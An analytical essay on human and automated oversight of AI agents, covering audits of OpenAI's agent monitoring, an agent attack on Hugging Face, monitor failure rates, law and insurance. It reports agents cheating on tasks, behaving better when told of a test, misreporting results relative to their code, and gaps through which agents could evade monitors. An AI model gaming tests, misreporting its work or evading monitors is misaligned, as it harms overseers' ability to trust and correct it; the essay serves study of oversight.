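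The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records of agents at work, or roughly 70 per person per day on site. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and METR could say whether it thought any important omission was left unexplained. METR acknowledged that, while editing, it was aware that a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This pressure is milder than the one on the steamboat inspector of 1838, whose fee came from the boat's owner, but both gave the investigator a reason to stay on good terms with those being inspected.

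The investigation also covered only what the agents did and did not assess OpenAI's own inquiry or planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data.

In a separate review from July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, as it was before the incident became public. Rein and Kaufman (2026) write in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they had access to the company's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published their conclusions on October 22.

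The reviewers found gaps in the system, including ways an agent could have avoided it. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that 75 to 94 per cent of the activity of agents running on OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For the company's internal coding agents the figure was 99.2 per cent, but a fault left about a tenth of that activity unmonitored from May to July, so the monitor covered at most about 89 per cent in that period. OpenAI's staff had noticed the fault before the review began and repaired it during the review.

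The reviewers also found that the system did not cover training by trial and error when they arrived, but OpenAI reported that it had been monitoring many such runs. The two statements may refer to different systems. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes.

OpenAI announced wider monitoring on August 26, two months before the public heard about the gaps, so publicity cannot have caused the change. The reviewers' private findings could have contributed, but the reasons OpenAI gives are the attack and its next model's abilities. On October 29, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) confirmed that the company was monitoring every trial-and-error training run and every test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Four layers of automated checks now come before the human response.

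METR (2026) had already described a similar three-week test of some of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. The test found several weaknesses, but none that seriously undermined the company's main safety claims. Anthropic had let an outsider test its monitors before any known attack of this kind, and OpenAI did so just afterwards.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The warnings in May and June are likely to matter to that argument, since OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

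### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to supervise AI systems. An organisation that uses a "high-risk" system, for example to rank job applicants, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. That is most of what an overseer needs, but the Act leaves out time. It does not require a new post, so an employer could add oversight to a personnel manager's duties, as English hospitals add clinical safety to existing jobs. The duty would probably not cover an agent that only handles shoe returns.

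Under the original Act, this duty would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. On that timetable, no employer would have to appoint anyone yet.

The Act may also barely apply to what happened at OpenAI. Küsters believes the attack probably falls outside its incident-reporting rules, because they exempt testing before a product goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the same doubt about the internal model that did most of the damage.

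The White House budget office told federal agencies in March 2024 to name chief AI officers, and a new administration kept the requirement in April 2025. These officers manage the risks of AI but must also promote its use, so the job is not strictly one of oversight. Agencies may give the title to an existing official.

The main federal measure for AI developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The companies can withdraw, so the Accord does not count as a mandate.

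The safety teams may make little difference at a company like OpenAI, which already had an internal group of safety leaders and a board committee on safety and security. Outside auditors could add more if they can examine work that a company would prefer to keep private. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, auditors may have to decide for themselves which controls are adequate, as the first steamboat inspectors did.

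Congress has not passed a law on the subject. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals, as of December 4, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

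The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing the problem at OpenAI. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies without needing an invitation, and they might see a warning in time to act on it. The draft would also make developers liable for certain harm their models caused to others without being instructed to. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it this December, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

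## How AI agents differ from the earlier technologies

AI agents are changing faster than steamboat boilers did. Congress could write a test pressure for boilers into the law of 1852 because the next year's boilers would be much like that year's. By the time most of the SAFE AI Act could take effect, it would apply to AI agents that nobody has built yet. Some of the other differences between AI agents and the earlier technologies could bring human supervision sooner, while others could delay it or replace it with software.

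### Models change faster than occupations form

American accountants took 34 years to get from their first course to a code of ethics, and health physicists had worked for 13 years before they agreed to form a society. AI models, by contrast, can change within a week. In November 2026, a blogger reported that models often kept cheating on a task even when it was obvious that somebody was testing them. Four days later, the same blogger reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that a new Anthropic model behaved differently (peralice, 2026).

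Anthropic had a similar problem when it paid another company to compare its programming agent with OpenAI's. The testers used the latest versions as of July 17. By the time Anthropic published the results on August 7, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), OpenAI had released a new version that could change the results.

A two-year course in supervising agents would therefore teach students about models that few people would still be using by graduation. Some skills would last longer, such as choosing a test that exposes an error, which many participants in the coding experiment could not do. But employers don't have to wait for a course. American nuclear plants had about two months to find shift advisors and were expected to use engineers they already employed.

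Speed is therefore more likely to delay a recognised occupation, and any law that depends on one, than to delay the first jobs. Speed also makes it risky to specify in law how people should supervise agents. A law passed in early 2026 might reasonably have required a person to approve every command an agent runs, but by August there was good evidence that software did this better than people.

### Software that watches software

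Claude Code's auto mode relies on an AI monitor, a model that reads what an agent does and blocks or flags anything that looks dangerous. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

Before the change, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent and approve or refuse its requests. Partway through each session, one request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

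| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a decline similar to the one Mackworth found.

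Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than programmers at a real company because they had none of their own work to lose. But the gap is too large for that to explain easily. The study can't show how well auto mode handles less obvious dangers. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version, used requests that were deliberately unclear about how much the agent could change. It found that auto mode missed a significantly higher share of dangerous actions than the 17 per cent Anthropic had reported in real use, partly because auto mode did not check the agent's edits to files.

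Other monitors have weaknesses that are hard to predict. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on records of different lengths. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results showed this weakness. A company that tested its monitor only on short tasks could easily choose one of these two for an agent that works all night.

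Monitors also produce false alarms. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that misses 17 per cent of these will catch 83. If it also flags 0.4 per cent of the safe actions, the false-alarm rate Anthropic reported for auto mode, it will raise about 4,000 false alarms. Someone who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 136 hours, and 98 per cent of the alarms would be false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39 and 58 per cent of the alarms from widely used monitors were false on test data. The share could be far higher in ordinary work, where dangerous actions are probably much rarer.

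OpenAI deals with this by adding more software. Its four automated layers are probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, OpenAI explains. They keep the human workload manageable, but each layer can also discard a real warning. The share of attacks that people end up acting on is roughly:

share acted on = share monitored × share flagged × share that reaches a person × share the person recognises

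If the four shares were 90, 90, 80 and 70 per cent, people would act on only 45 per cent of attacks, even though no single step looks bad.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for a real company. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, examined how Anthropic and OpenAI check monitors that read agents' records after the event. Both companies test them with invented records of attacks. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these records but not how often the records reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything its employees had noticed independently, which is not very reassuring if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the missing rates and the time between an attack and its detection.

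AI monitors therefore make companies less likely to hire people to approve individual actions, but they create a different job, checking the monitors. That job would include planting false attacks, as airports do with images of weapons, and looking for activity the monitors don't cover, such as OpenAI's tests in July. But companies can easily postpone hiring someone for it, because a monitor that misses everything raises no alerts, and neither does one with nothing to find.

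### Agents that recognise a test

AI agents can behave differently when they are being watched, much as a railway conductor who pockets fares will probably stop while an auditor is on the train. Boiler inspectors did not face this problem, because a boiler that fails at 165 pounds of pressure will fail whether or not anyone is watching.

The blogger peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark for measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. An inspector who announced the test would have seen Fable 5.2 cheat about a fifth as often as it did without the announcement. But the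 experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

A second discovery may worry overseers more. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest on other tasks that peralice at first thought the scoring software had wrongly marked some attempts as cheating. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed from those in its code, and that the software had been right. A reviewer who read only the descriptions would have missed the cheating.

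Anthropic checks for the same problem by examining models' internal activity during its audits. For Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2, it found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit records, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

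The adjustment might even go the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed the results substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps. A poor result may therefore come from a model that has misunderstood what the tester wants.

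In either case, testing an agent before use is less informative than testing a boiler, which strengthens the argument for supervising agents while they work. Current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and Rein points out that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the agents' records. Those records help only as long as the agent can't tamper with them, so Rein wants companies to protect the software that stores and displays them as carefully as any other security system.

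If AI agents hid their misbehavior by behaving well whenever someone was looking, employers could still be slow to hire human supervisors. Employers often need to see a failure before they pay for an overseer, and they would notice fewer small failures from such agents.

### Who pays when an agent harms a stranger

Knight Capital's faulty program lost Knight's own money, while OpenAI's agents did much of their damage to Hugging Face. A company has an obvious reason to supervise its agent better if the agent deletes the company's own customer records. It has much less reason to do so if the agent breaks into another company's computers, unless a court makes it pay for the damage or an insurer demands precautions.

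Courts have not settled much yet. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, which found that the number of AI-related lawsuits rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. But most of these lawsuits have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and what companies told their shareholders. California's case against OpenAI is closer to the question of who pays for what an agent does to outsiders.

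Insurers could act sooner, but many are moving to exclude AI instead. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced three exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. Two of them apply to injuries and property damage, the main things a business buys general liability insurance for. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to almost any use of AI, and even to a failure to notice that somebody else's material came from AI.

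Verisk's exclusions are optional, and in July 2026 Insurance Journal reported that nobody yet knew how many insurers would use them. Some may prefer to cover AI at a higher price. The law firm Jones Day (2026) advises that other policies might still pay for some losses. If an AI system failed and disrupted a company's deliveries, the company's cyber or property insurance might cover the lost business. A company could then be insured for harm its AI does to the company but not for an injury to a stranger.

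In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that by November insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. Her company sells insurers evidence about AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. But the head of the insurance broker Marsh also warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

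An exclusion could make a company more careful, because the company would have to pay for the harm itself. This works only if the company knows about the exclusion, and Kenneally thinks most don't. The company must also be able to pay. A company worth $2 million that causes $10 million of harm can lose only $2 million, so it has too little reason to prevent the other $8 million.

Exclusions also remove Hartford's reason for inspecting boilers, since an insurer that excludes AI agents loses nothing when one goes wrong. A start-up called Harbor comes closest to Hartford's approach so far. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor wants to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Software would have to do most of that monitoring, so even this insurance might not require anyone to hire a human overseer.

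Hinton reports that standard security controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents, so insurers can't simply reuse the precautions they already require against hackers. Until insurers find out what does help, the question of who bears the loss will probably delay supervision of agents that mainly endanger people outside the company. Companies whose agents could ruin them have more reason to start supervising early.

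### Supervision as a selling point

One forecast, which Harbor is betting on, is that supervision will come before a disaster because companies can't sell agents without it. A hospital or bank that buys an agent can't easily judge how often it will fail, and may have just lost its insurance for such failures. If a seller offers to watch the agent and pay for its mistakes, the buyer can agree without understanding the technology. Large customers already get more say over supervision than individuals do. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, it initially kept the old setting for its biggest business customers so their administrators could review the change.

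But customers pay for protection from their own losses. A bank might insist on a supervisor for an agent that moves the bank's money and care much less about supervising one that sends misleading advertisements to the public. Customers also want reassurance, which is cheaper to supply than safety. Harbor had just raised $10 million, and Knight Capital lost 46 times as much in 45 minutes. The forecast is more convincing for supervision in general than for human supervision, since a buyer may be satisfied with an automated monitor.

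### After a warning shot

People who work on AI safety call a serious but survivable accident a warning shot. One forecast is that companies and governments will neglect supervision until a warning shot frightens them, and then introduce it quickly. Three Mile Island and OpenAI's announcement of wider monitoring about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face both fit this forecast.

However, an accident may lead only to paperwork. The safety documents that OpenAI proposes for AI training could be neglected as widely as the safety cases for English hospital software. OpenAI's rule for pausing agents after a severe alert does change what staff do during an emergency. But much of the company's response has been better software, so an accident could lead to much more monitoring software and only a few more people supervising agents.

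A more serious objection is that the first major failure might be too large to learn from. If a technology will have ten failures of different sizes, in random order, there is a one in ten chance that the first will be the worst. That chance should be lower if agents become more powerful over time, because early failures would then tend to be smaller. It would be higher if agents hid minor misbehaviour, or if thousands of copies shared a fault and failed together. Steamboat owners had decades of separate explosions to learn from, and anyone who relies on a small early failure to warn them about AI agents is assuming that agents will also have small, separate failures first.

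### People who slow the work

The third forecast is that companies will remove people from supervision because they slow the work down. The best evidence is Anthropic's decision about Claude Code. The company argues that constant requests for approval interrupt programmers without making them safer, and its test supports both points. Businesses that adopted auto mode produced about 25 per cent more code changes, though the keenest users may have adopted it first. Many programmers had already stopped checking for themselves, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. If people are slower than the software and catch fewer dangerous commands, it is hard to see why an employer would keep paying them to supervise.

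Anthropic removed people from the task of approving individual commands, which they did badly, but people may do other kinds of oversight better. Users rejected only 3 per cent of requests to run a command but 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when there is something to think about. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, agents in auto mode work alone, and engineers review the finished changes. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the software blocks an agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, and the agent can't make progress. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

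Those remaining tasks will last only as long as people do them better than software or someone insists that a person do them. A programmer who reviews finished code still supervises as a side task, as before auto mode. Anthropic's change removed millions of small decisions from people who never held oversight jobs, so we can't tell from it whether companies will hire people mainly to check the software that now makes those decisions.
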